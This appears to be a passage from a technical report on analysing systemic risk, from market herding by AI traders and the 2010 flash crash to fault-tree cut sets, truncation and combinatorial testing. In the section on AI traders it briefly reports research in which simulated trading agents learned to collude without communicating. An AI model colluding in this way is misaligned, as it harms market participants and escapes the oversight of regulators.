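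Many of the scenarios that survive these checks are possible but would not last. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, looks for the ones that would. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. In this invented example, a positive score pushes a factor towards trouble and a negative score pushes it away:

| If this is the case | Push towards falling prices | Push towards agents selling | Push towards buyers withdrawing |
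|---|---|---|---|
| Prices are steady | – | −2 | −1 |
| Prices are falling | – | +2 | +1 |
| Agents hold their shares | −2 | – | −1 |
| Agents are selling | +2 | – | +1 |
| Buyers are present | −1 | 0 | – |
| Buyers have withdrawn | +1 | 0 | – |

To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the pushes on each factor from the other two. The scenario is self-consistent if every factor is in the state that its total favours. Suppose prices are falling and agents are selling, but buyers are still present. The total push on buyers to withdraw is 1 + 1 = 2, so they should withdraw, and the scenario fails the test.

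Only two of the eight scenarios pass. In the first, the market is calm, agents hold their shares and buyers are present. In the second, prices are falling, agents are selling and buyers have withdrawn. The totals for the second scenario are 3, 2 and 2.

If agents instead tend to buy when prices fall, the score linking falling prices to selling changes from +2 to −2. The crash then fails the test, and only the calm market passes. Whether a crash can sustain itself depends on one expert judgement about how agents react to falling prices, and much of the dispute over AI trading is about that judgement.

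### Scenario discovery

Where an analyst has a numerical model, a computer can search for the dangerous conditions. Suppose that prices fall by x%, some funds respond by selling, and their sales push prices down further, which prompts more selling. Let s be the share of funds whose models sell when prices fall. Let d be the further fall that would follow each 1% fall if every fund sold. Each round of selling then lowers prices by g = s × d times as much as the round before, and the total fall is

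x + gx + g²x + … = x/(1 − g), for g below 1.

If g is 0.5, the total is twice the initial fall. Nobody knows s or d, so the analyst runs this illustrative model 10,000 times, with values of both spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run is marked as bad if the total is at least twice the initial fall, and about 1,534 runs are bad.

Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in 2010, is a search for a simple region of the inputs that contains most of the bad runs. A common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the proportion of bad runs among those left. Analysts describe the resulting region by its coverage, the share of all bad runs that lie inside it, and its density, the share of the runs inside it that are bad.

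| Region | Runs inside | Bad runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10,000 | 1,534 | 100% | 15% |
| s and d both at least 0.5 | 2,500 | 1,534 | 100% | 61% |
| s and d both at least 0.6 | 1,600 | 1,357 | 88% | 85% |
| s and d both at least 0.7 | 900 | 899 | 59% | 99.9% |

A supervisor who wants an early warning might choose 0.5, which catches every case but raises many false alarms, while one planning to impose costly limits on firms would probably want the higher density. Either way, the region works like a cut set with thresholds, because the bad outcome occurs only when there are many similar sellers and the market cannot absorb their sales.

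Density depends on how the analyst samples the inputs, so it is not a probability. In this example, 15% of the runs are bad because the analyst spread the inputs evenly. If s never exceeds 0.2 in real markets, the total fall is at most a quarter larger than the initial one, and the bad outcome cannot occur in this model. If the bad runs lie in two separate regions, the analyst has to set aside the runs in the first region and search again.

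### Working back from a loss

In the grid search, the attacker looked for the largest loss it could cause by destroying a fixed number of components. A reverse stress test instead fixes the loss and looks for the most plausible conditions that produce it. British regulators have required banks to run such tests since 2010, and banks often do so by having managers discuss what could ruin the firm. The mathematical version needs a measure of plausibility.

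For a single factor, such as share prices, an analyst can count how many standard deviations a move is from normal. With several factors, the Mahalanobis distance D does the same while allowing for their tendency to move together:

D² = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x.

Here x lists how far each factor is from normal, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the factors' variances and the strength of the links between them. For two factors that are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from normal and have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

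D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

If the loss is a weighted sum of the moves, wᵀx, the task is to make D² as small as possible while keeping wᵀx equal to the chosen loss L. At the nearest point, no small change that leaves the loss the same can reduce D². That requires the gradient of D², which is 2Σ⁻¹x, to be a multiple of w, so x must be a multiple of Σw. Choosing the multiple that gives a loss of L leads to

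x* = L Σw / (wᵀΣw), with D = L / √(wᵀΣw).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund holds half its money in shares and half in bonds, and that losing 10% in a month would ruin it. The standard deviation of monthly price changes is 4% for shares and 2% for bonds. In calm markets their correlation is −0.5, which means bonds tend to rise when shares fall. In a crisis it rises to +0.5.

| Correlation | Most plausible ruinous conditions | Distance D |
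|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (calm) | Shares fall 20%, bonds do not move | 5.8 |
| +0.5 (crisis) | Shares fall 14.3%, bonds fall 5.7% | 3.8 |

If price changes follow a normal distribution, the calm-market correlation implies ruin about once in 21 million years. The crisis correlation implies ruin about once in 1,060 years, or about 20,000 times as often. Price swings also grow in a crisis. Doubling both standard deviations halves D to 1.9, which gives the fund about a 1-in-34 chance of ruin each month while those conditions last.

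The calm-market correlation also produces the wrong scenario, a crash in shares that the fund could protect itself against by buying more bonds. In a crisis, the bonds would add to the loss. Shares and bonds fell together in 2022, for example. An analyst can instead estimate Σ from past crises, but these have been few and varied, so repeating the test with several correlations is safer.

The same calculation can include the failure of a learned model. Suppose the fund relies on a hedging program that halves any loss by selling futures, which are contracts to trade later at a price agreed now, as prices fall. To lose 10%, the fund must either meet conditions that would otherwise cost it 20% or lose the program. For normally distributed moves, the probability density is proportional to e^(−D²/2). An outage with probability p multiplies it by p, which has the same effect as adding 2 ln(1/p)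 to D². With the crisis correlation and an outage probability of 1 in 1,000, the two routes compare as follows:

- Program working: D² = 57.1.
- Program offline: D² + 2 ln(1,000) = 14.3 + 13.8 = 28.1.

An outage during a smaller market fall is therefore the more plausible route to ruin. The value of p should be the probability of an outage during market stress, when trading systems carry their heaviest loads. If that probability is 1 in 10, the total drops to 18.9.

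Even when the program works, it protects only the fund that owns it. If many funds use similar programs, they all sell futures as prices fall, which increases s in the feedback model. A reverse stress test of a single fund would not show this effect.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the collapse that September. According to the report, the main share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon amid worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price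 or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them among themselves. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. All this trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few new buyers. If each contract it sold changed hands m times in the next minute, the volume would settle at

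ordinary volume / (1 − 0.09m).

With a hypothetical m of 5, the volume is 1.8 times the ordinary volume. With an m of 10, it is ten times the ordinary volume, and with an m of 12 or more, it would grow without limit.

The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose. Many firms' systems had stopped trading individual shares after the sudden moves, which left few buyers. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% away from those moments earlier, some at a cent or less.

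The inquiry described a compound failure in which no component broke. The failure required a nervous market, a large sale, a rule that ignored price and buyers who withdrew. This account may be incomplete, because the 2010 report did not identify Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with placing large orders that day that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The episode is good evidence that prices and orders can reinforce each other within minutes, but it provides little evidence about learned models, because the seller's program followed a fixed rule.

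### Whether AI traders move together

Similar models can make a market fragile without changing how any one fund behaves. Suppose that 100 equal funds each sell after 30% of price shocks, that a shock lowers prices by 5% and that d is 0.8. If the funds decide independently, about 30 of them sell after each shock, so g is 0.24 and the total fall is 6.6%. If they all use one model, they all sell after 30% of shocks and none sells after the rest. When they all sell, g is 0.8 and the total fall is 25%. Each fund's own trading record looks the same in both cases, so a supervisor has to compare the funds to detect the difference.

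Few firms yet let AI trade alone. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents to a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026 used AI, but cautions that the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector. Among the 105 firms that answered in full, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These figures cover all uses, not only trading. In a separate survey that European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde cited in a speech, 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades (The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting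 risks*). Traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while.

Most evidence on how such agents would behave comes from experiments, and some of it is reassuring. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. The language models relied mainly on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people do, although they herded more when told explicitly to maximise profit.

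This supports the view that AI could steady markets because programs don't panic, but the experiment gave each trader a different clue. Funds that use the same model may interpret the same news in the same way and then sell together, even if none of them is watching the others. The models' errors may also be correlated, as happens with other kinds of models trained on the same data.

A JPMorgan test is weak evidence of how AI agents would act in a new market crash. Business Standard's *JPMorgan's AI agents outperform 60/40 portfolio in historical backtests* reports that the bank's strategists built eight agents on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and had them divide money between shares and bonds over the past two decades of market data. All eight did better, after adjusting for risk, than a fixed mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, and the best earned 0.7 percentage points a year more. The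 strategists warned against trusting "in-sample" answers. The models' training data probably included accounts of the crashes in the test period. The article doesn't report how often the eight agents shifted money in the same direction at the same time, which a supervisor would want to know.

Data from real funds are sparse. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that exchange-traded funds run with AI typically replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took over a year. Some of the AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. The increase is consistent with herding, but it could also include buying from distressed sellers.

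The feedback model can also include funds with different strategies. If a share b of the funds buys when prices fall, then g = (s − b) × d. In an illustrative market with s = 0.5 and d = 0.8, a 5% shock grows to 8.3% without such buyers and to 6.0% if b is 0.3. If the buyers outnumber the sellers, prices fall by less than the initial shock. AI would therefore steady markets if it led firms to adopt different strategies and some of those firms had the money and authority to buy in a crash.

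However, much of the selling in a crisis is forced. A fund that has borrowed to invest must sell when its lenders demand repayment, whatever its model recommends. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that many hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in government bonds, and that their sales contributed to a recent rise in French borrowing costs. The sales had a limited effect on other countries' bonds. The report does not attribute them to AI, and they would have happened even if the funds had used diverse models.

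Agents that learn by trial and error raise a different worry. Lagarde cited research in which trading programs in simulated markets learned to collude without communicating. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a similar warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. Hall also fears that liquidity, the ease of finding a buyer, could fall. Thirteen months earlier, he had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports.

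### Shared suppliers

Firms in a market that share a supplier can all lose their models at once. Lagarde described such a case from June 2026. An American export-control directive covering two advanced AI models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. Access to one model returned weeks later, while the other remained available only to organisations that the US government had vetted. A bank's tests of the models' accuracy or the supplier's computers would not have revealed this risk.

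A supplier outage might do little harm in a calm market but deepen a crash. Suppose that, in the illustrative market, the 30% of funds that buy in a crash all depend on one supplier. If it fails during the 5% shock, b drops to zero and the total fall grows from 6.0% to 8.3%, although nobody has sold more than they would have otherwise. If the supplier ran the sellers' models instead, an outage would reduce the fall. An analyst therefore needs to know how many firms depend on a supplier, which firms they are, and what their models do in a crisis.

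Recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank of England to warn financial firms against relying on a single provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Britain has a legal regime for supervising suppliers that the financial system depends on. In April 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the government had not committed to bringing large AI and cloud companies under this regime before the end of the year (CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). The government expected to make its first decisions in 2026.

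### What supervisors have tested

The Treasury Committee had also recommended that the Bank run stress tests specific to AI, as PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports. In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied that the Bank was already analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, and that simulations would examine herding that could amplify a sell-off. Supervisors have begun, announced or discussed several tests that involve AI, described in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) and UA.News' *Australia’s regulator to conduct AI risk stress tests*:

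| Test | Part played by AI | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England exercise on private markets | AI companies lose value and AI development slows during a deep global recession | Under way, due to conclude in 2027 |
| Bank of England operational resilience test | Advanced AI increases the threat of cyber attacks and lost services | Announced for 2027 |
| Australian Prudential Regulation Authority tests | Hypothetical crises that could arise from AI | Announced for 2027 |
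| Bank of England's next system-wide exercise | One of several possible subjects | Undecided |

None of these has produced a published result or yet committed to a scenario in which AI traders sell together. The Bank's estimate of a 2.2-point loss of output concerns the value of AI companies and would apply even if no fund used AI to trade.

The most direct work on herding is Project Logos, a simulation that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will compare portfolio managers based on language models with others that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that strengthen or weaken correlated decisions (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). When BIS last updated the project's page in June 2026, the work was under way and had no findings to report. Its results could replace the guessed score in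 a cross-impact table with a measured one, at least for the models in the simulation.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. It has since issued 12 practices for responsible adoption, in areas such as testing and incident management. These practices apply to individual firms, but the Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that AI agents could destabilise markets even if each one worked as intended.

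A system-wide exercise suits that danger better than a test of one bank at a time. In the private-markets exercise, the Bank asks firms what they would do after a shock and studies how their actions affect one another (Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026)). A firm may not be able to predict what a learned model will decide, but it can run the model. A supervisor could send every firm the same thousand scenarios, collect their models' orders and calculate the share that would sell in each. This would measure s directly, including cases where nearly all the models sell at once. The supervisor would then need to lower prices to reflect those sales and run the models again, because their next decisions depend on the new prices.

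The Bank is also considering "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). The five-second pause of 2010 suggests a halt can work if it comes early. In the illustrative market where every fund uses one model, the 5% shock grows to 12.2% after two rounds of selling and towards 25% if nobody intervenes. Nine-tenths of that fall takes ten rounds. If each round takes a day, regulators have two working weeks to respond, but if each takes a second, only an automatic halt could act in time.

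## How the number of combinations outgrows the analysis

The illustrative control room had five basic events and two minimal cut sets, few enough to work through by hand. A system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs that could fail together and 166,167,000 triples. The table below assumes, for illustration, that components fail independently and that a computer can test one combination in a thousandth of a second. It also assumes that each component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being down in normal conditions and a 1 in 100 chance in a crisis.

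| Components down together | Possible combinations | Average number down at any moment | Average number down in a crisis | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 0.50 | 50 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 0.17 | 166 | 46 hours |
| 4 | 41 billion | 0.041 | 414 | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 0.0083 | 825 | 261 years |

In normal conditions, the chance that any given three components are all down at once is one in a billion. But there are so many possible triples that on average 0.17 of them are down at any moment. The chance that at least three components are down is lower, about 8%, because four components down at once count as four triples in the average.

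### When rare combinations add up

Most triples are harmless, so the risk depends on how many are dangerous. Each dangerous triple adds about a billionth to the share of time the system is down. A hundred thousand of them add up to about 1/10,000 of the time, or 53 minutes a year, although they make up only about 1 in 1,660 triples. An engineer who tested 100 triples at random would most likely find no dangerous ones.

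Backup equipment can easily produce a very large number of failure combinations. Suppose a service has three parallel lines with 50 parts each, and the failure of any part stops its line. The service fails when at least one part in every line fails, which can happen through 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 different combinations of three parts. If each part fails independently 1 time in 1,000, the service fails about 1 time in 8,600.

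In normal conditions, larger combinations occur less often than smaller ones, so an analyst has some reason to stop at triples. In the crisis, failures rise tenfold, which makes triples 1,000 times as common, and quadruples occur more often than triples. Larger combinations are also more likely to be dangerous, because they leave less of the system working. An analyst who uses normal failure rates to decide where to stop may therefore leave out most of the risk in a crisis.

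### Long lists and hard calculations

Large numbers of combinations cause several problems, and a system can have one without the others. The list of minimal cut sets may be too long to write down. The exact probability may take too long to calculate. If the order of failures matters, the model may have too many states to store.

A voting gate that fails when 10 of its 20 inputs fail has 184,756 minimal cut sets. No tree of AND, OR and voting gates with 20 basic events can have more. Yet a binary decision diagram for this gate needs only 110 questions, because after each answer it matters only how many inputs have failed so far, and not which ones. For a k-of-n gate the number of questions is k × (n − k + 1). Ruijters and Stoelinga give the same idea as a formula:

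P(k of n) = p × P(k−1 of n−1) + (1 − p) × P(k of n−1).

Here p is the failure probability of the first input in the calculation. If each input fails independently with probability 0.1, the gate fails with a probability of about 7.2 in a million. Adding the probabilities of the cut sets gives 18.5 in a million, about 2.6 times the correct value, because the sum counts some failures more than once. For example, when exactly 11 inputs fail, 11 cut sets occur at once.

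Ruijters and Stoelinga also describe the complexity of decision diagrams as exponential in the number of inputs to a voting gate. That can't be right for a gate whose inputs are separate basic events, and it seems to conflict with their remark that the diagrams represent symmetric functions very compactly. Decision diagrams can also help with much larger trees. According to the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007), the consultant Steve Epstein showed a committee advising the US nuclear regulator a diagram with 37,000 nodes that encoded a billion cut sets. He added that a billion cut sets are "hard to review", so an analyst who can calculate the probability quickly may still be unable to read the list.

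A short list can also make the probability of failure hard to calculate. Suppose a system has 100 basic events and 300 dangerous pairs, with each event in six of the pairs. The list fits on a few pages, but an exact calculation has to account for every way the pairs can occur together. If each event had a probability of one half, all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of events would be equally likely. The probability of failure would then be the share of combinations that contain a dangerous pair, so calculating it would amount to counting those combinations.

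Finding one such combination is trivial, but counting them all is hard. In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined a class of counting problems called #P ("sharp P") and showed that for some of them, counting the solutions is hard even when finding one is easy. Scott Provan and Michael Ball showed in 1983 that calculating the probability that a network stays connected is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in the class. A fast method for any #P-hard problem would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly, and nobody has found one. Rauzy, in *Binary Decision Diagrams for Reliability Studies*, notes that the difficulty remains even for ordinary fault trees, in which an extra failure never helps the system.

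But #P-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. If each event in the example has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the 300 pairs add up to 3 in 10,000, which is within about 0.5% of the true probability. If each has a probability of 1 in 10, as might happen in a severe crisis, the sum is 3, which is too large to be a probability. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2020) adapted nuclear methods to power grids. Its program takes a list of outage combinations that cause problems, with outage rates and durations, and estimates the risk with both approximate and exact methods.

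Twenty components that can each either work or fail have 1,048,576 possible combined states. If the model must also record the order in which they failed, there are 6.6 billion billion possible histories. Even without order, storing one probability for each state of 40 components takes about 9 terabytes. If the 40 components are identical, the model may only need to record how many are down, which takes 41 states.

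*Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (2018) argues that the amount of computation required affects how analysts model systems. Fault trees and event trees cannot faithfully represent idle backups or shared repair staff. Analysts still use them for most industrial studies because richer models take more computation to solve and safety standards recommend the trees. The paper adds that analysts come to think about the system in terms of these trees and sometimes don't document the approximations.

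### Dropping rare cut sets

When a list of cut sets is too long, most programs truncate it by dropping every cut set whose probability falls below a chosen cut-off. Dropping one has little effect, but ten million dropped cut sets, each with a probability of 1 in 100 billion, have a combined probability of about 1 in 10,000.

An ordinary design can contain millions of minimal cut sets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has four parallel lines with 56 parts each, and that each part fails 1 time in 560 and stops its line. Each line then fails about 1 time in 10, and all four fail together about 1 time in 10,000. The system has 56⁴ = 9,834,496 minimal cut sets, each with a probability of about 1 in 100 billion. A program that discards cut sets with probabilities below 1 in 10 billion would drop all of them and give the system a failure probability of zero.

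Epstein and Rauzy (2010) give a similar example in *Can We Trust PSA?*. A program keeps a thousand cut sets, each with a probability of 1 in a billion, and drops a million, each with a probability of 1 in 100 billion. The sets it drops have ten times the total probability of those it keeps. They add that most practitioners largely ignore this problem.

Nuclear analysts check the cut-off by lowering it tenfold at a time and recalculating until the total almost stops rising. The standard for nuclear risk assessments from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society gives an example of sufficient convergence, in which each tenfold reduction changes the estimated frequency of core damage by less than the one before, and the last changes it by less than 5%.

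This check can fail. Suppose the four-line system also has other ways to fail, which account for a further 1 in 10,000:

| Cut-off | Sum of the cut sets kept (per million) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 90 | – |
| 1 in a billion | 98 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 200 | 100% |

An analyst who applied the 5% criterion would stop at the third row and miss half the risk. The check works well when the contribution of rarer cut sets declines smoothly. It is less reliable for systems with many near-identical parts, whose cut sets have similar probabilities and may all fall just below the cut-off.

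A program can also keep a running total of the probability it drops. If it abandons an unfinished combination, the probability of the events already in it is an upper limit on the loss. In the control room, dropping "reserve short, operator does not notice, forecasts mislead" before analyzing the forecasts would lose at most 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The true loss would be 2.2 in a million, so the limit is about 900 times too high.

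Truncation makes the estimate too low, adding up overlapping cut sets makes it too high, and an analyst usually can't tell which error is larger. Epstein and Rauzy compared the usual method with exact results for 181 accident sequences in which a Japanese nuclear plant loses outside power. The usual method's estimates were too low for 53 sequences and too high for the other 128, and they ranked the sequences in a different order from the exact results. Nine of the estimates were at least 50% too low. Some of the errors arose instead because cut sets leave out the safeguards that worked in a sequence.

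This was a single model, and its errors may matter less than they seem to. A committee member asked Epstein whether the largest errors affected only very rare sequences, and he could not remember. If they did, the plant's total risk would hardly change.

Rankings of individual components are more sensitive to dropped cut sets than the total is. Suppose that a program keeps one cut set with a probability of 1 in a million and drops another, {B, Q}, in which B has a probability of 1 in 100 million and Q of 1 in 10,000. The dropped set has a probability of 1 in a trillion, so leaving it out barely changes the total. But if staff switch B off for maintenance, the system fails whenever Q occurs, and its failure probability rises about a hundredfold, while the shortened list shows no change. Regenerating the cut sets with B already failed corrects the error. Epstein also described a study of a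 French reactor model in which the importance rankings kept changing as the cut-off fell, even at levels low enough for a good estimate of the total.

### Solving a tree in pieces

An independent module is a branch of the tree that shares no basic event with the rest. An analyst can solve it separately and replace it with a single event. In the four-line system, each line is a module with a failure probability of about 1 in 10. Replacing each line with a single event leaves one cut set, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which is above any sensible cut-off.

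This works only if the lines share nothing. In Rauzy's experience, large models have few independent modules, probably because so many systems in a plant rely on the same power and cooling. AI-dependent systems also often share data feeds, cloud services and base models. An analyst can solve the modules separately for each state of a shared part, as with the overloaded robotaxi staff. But ten shared parts with two states each can require 1,024 cases, and thirty can require over a billion. Ignoring the sharing would make the tree easy to solve again but give the wrong answer.

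Calculating bounds instead of the exact probability also saves work. The sum of the cut-set probabilities is an upper bound, and subtracting from it the probability of each pair of cut sets occurring together gives a lower bound. Epstein and Rauzy apply this to a gate that fails when 3 of 6 inputs fail, each with a probability of 0.1. The bounds are 0.010 and 0.020, and the exact answer is 0.016. These bounds may be enough for a decision if the safety limit is 0.05, but not if it is 0.015. For the 10-of-20 gate, the lower bound requires 17 billion pairs of cut sets and is negative.

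### Testing every small combination

Engineers can test combinations directly if they can run the system or a program that controls it. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a word processor with ten on/off settings for highlighted text, such as bold and underline. Testing every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests. But if every failure depends on at most three settings, the tests only need to include each on/off combination of any three settings at least once.

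There are 120 ways to choose three settings and 8 on/off patterns for each choice, or 960 combinations in all. One test contains 120 of them at once, so at least 8 tests are necessary. The guide prints a set of 13 that covers all 960. Such a set is called a covering array. For n settings with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t settings grows roughly in proportion to

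vᵗ × log n.

The number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of settings, but much faster with the size of the combinations covered. Testing every combination of values for any six settings, rather than any three, takes about 8 times as many tests if each setting has two values, and about 1,000 times as many if each has ten.

The method depends on how many settings a failure needs. In a NASA database that Kuhn and colleagues cite, one setting was enough to trigger 67% of failures, at most two were needed for 93%, and at most three for 98%. In the other applications they studied, it took combinations of up to four to six settings to account for every failure. NIST's *Our Research Program* cites thousands of failure reports in which no failure needed more than six settings. NIST therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though its *Combinatorial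 Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that they do not guarantee finding every defect. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary of six of the studies, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

These records contain only failures that somebody noticed and explained, which is one reason for caution. A failure that needs eight conditions would occur rarely and be hard to diagnose. SBA Research (2019) points out that testing and use remove the simple faults first, which leaves a larger share of complicated ones. The finding also concerns software inputs and settings and does not carry over to redundant equipment, because a system with four parallel lines is designed so that it takes at least four failures to stop it.

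Researchers have adapted combinatorial testing to machine learning. In 2019 Lei Ma and colleagues published DeepCT, which treats the output ranges of a neural network's neurons as the settings and generates tests that cover their combinations. In 2021 Erin Lanus and colleagues proposed comparing data sets by listing the combinations that occur where a model will be used but not in its training data.

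The control room could use both ideas. Suppose it describes each evening by ten conditions, such as temperature and wind, with four levels each. That gives over a million kinds of evening but only 7,680 three-way combinations, and Kuhn and colleagues report that 151 tests can cover them all. Comparing the 7,680 with the training records would show, for example, whether the records include a heatwave on a public holiday with little wind.

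But nobody knows the right forecast for an evening invented for a test. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem. Their easiest remedy is to check whether any test makes the program crash, though this check would miss most wrong forecasts.

### What learned components add

Most inputs to a forecasting model are continuous, so a tester must divide each into a few bands and pick a value from each. In ordinary software, conditions in the code such as "pressure below 10" show where to divide, but a neural network has no such conditions to read. Suppose a model fails only between 38 and 39 degrees when humidity is between 60% and 65%. If the tester uses bands of 10 degrees and 20 percentage points, a random test within the right pair of bands has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the failure. Halving the width of every band would improve those odds but multiply the number of three-way tests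 by about eight.

It is also doubtful that failures of neural networks need as few conditions as failures of ordinary programs. SBA Research suggests that the pattern in ordinary software comes from its branches, the points where a program checks a few conditions and chooses what to do next. In a sample of 7,685 branch conditions from avionics software, the number of variables per condition followed a pattern similar to that of faults in untested programs. This explanation does not apply to a neural network, which typically calculates its output from weighted sums of all its inputs. Relying on the six-factor limit for a learned model would require new evidence.

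Learned components change more often than pumps. If a system has six of them and developers retrain each one monthly on a different date, the system has a new configuration about every five days. It is easy to recalculate a fault tree that often, but hard to collect evidence for its probabilities. At one test per evening, supporting a failure probability of 1 in 100 took 300 evenings without a failure. Replaying old evenings is faster, but the operator must do it for every new version and check whether that version fails on the same evenings as the other components.

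Some systems gain and lose components while they run, for example when an AI agent starts other agents to help with a task. *Notes on Computational Uncertainties* places models of such systems in the class that is hardest to analyze. These models are as general as a programming language, so for some questions about them, no algorithm always gives an answer, however long it runs.

Learned components may also have links that no diagram records. Two suppliers may have trained their models on the same purchased data, or one model's output may have become part of another's training data. An analyst who spent one minute checking each pair of 1,000 components for such links would need 8,325 hours, or about four working years. Missing one such link can matter more than dropping thousands of cut sets. A shared fault that disables three components 1 time in a million adds as much risk as 1,000 dangerous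 triples of independent components in the first table.

### What faster computers and AI can solve

A computer a thousand times as fast could test all the five-component combinations in the first table in about three months instead of 261 years. But if a method's work doubles with each added component, the same speedup allows only ten more components.

Better algorithms have probably helped as much as faster machines. Rauzy thought large nuclear event trees could not be calculated exactly. But Epstein told the committee in 2007 that Olivier Nusbaumer had just solved a very large model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland exactly, without truncation. Nusbaumer used binary decision diagrams, as he describes in *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2007).

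AI could speed up such calculations further, for example by learning to choose a good order for the questions in a decision diagram. This use is safe because a bad order makes the diagram larger but leaves the answer exact. Using AI to decide which combinations to skip is riskier, as shown by the grid surrogate that classified a dangerous pair as safe. AI programs also have the same limits as any other program, so they may do well on real trees, which often have helpful structure, without being fast on every tree.

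Uncertain inputs also limit the accuracy of an exact calculation. The new forecasting model's failure probability in heatwaves could be anywhere up to 35%, so removing a 10% truncation error would barely improve an estimate that relies on it.

AI may be more useful for finding hidden links, because it can read contracts, configuration files and technical documents far faster than an analyst. Suppose that 500 of the 499,500 pairs have a hidden link, and that an AI tool finds 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. Engineers would have 5,440 pairs to review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 900 hours, roughly a ninth of the time needed to spend one minute on every pair. The tool would miss 50 links, probably including those that nobody wrote down, such as a data set that two suppliers bought from the same broker and never disclosed.

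## What the analysis leaves out, and how well past studies have done

A fault tree can accurately describe every combination of failures it contains and still omit the one that causes an accident. Completeness is the extent to which an analysis includes all the ways a system can fail. Analysts cannot measure it directly, because they cannot count the failures they never listed. They can get indirect evidence by comparing the results of separate teams who studied the same plant, or by comparing old predictions with later accidents. Most of this evidence comes from nuclear and chemical plants.

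### Separate teams, one plant

In the 1980s the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, began a series of four benchmark exercises. According to Poucet's *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (1991), they covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and whole accident sequences. In the first, teams independently analysed the auxiliary feedwater system, which cools the reactor when the main pumps stop, at the Paluel plant in France. The highest estimate of the system's failure probability was well over ten times the lowest. Agreeing on a single fault tree narrowed the gap, but the estimates still differed because the teams used different failure data.

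Differences in data alone can produce a large gap between two analysts' estimates. When the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, compiled published failure rates, it found that figures for the same component failing in the same way differed by perhaps as much as a factor of 100. If two analysts used identical trees but took their data from opposite ends of that range, their estimates for a cut set of two such components would differ by a factor of 10,000.

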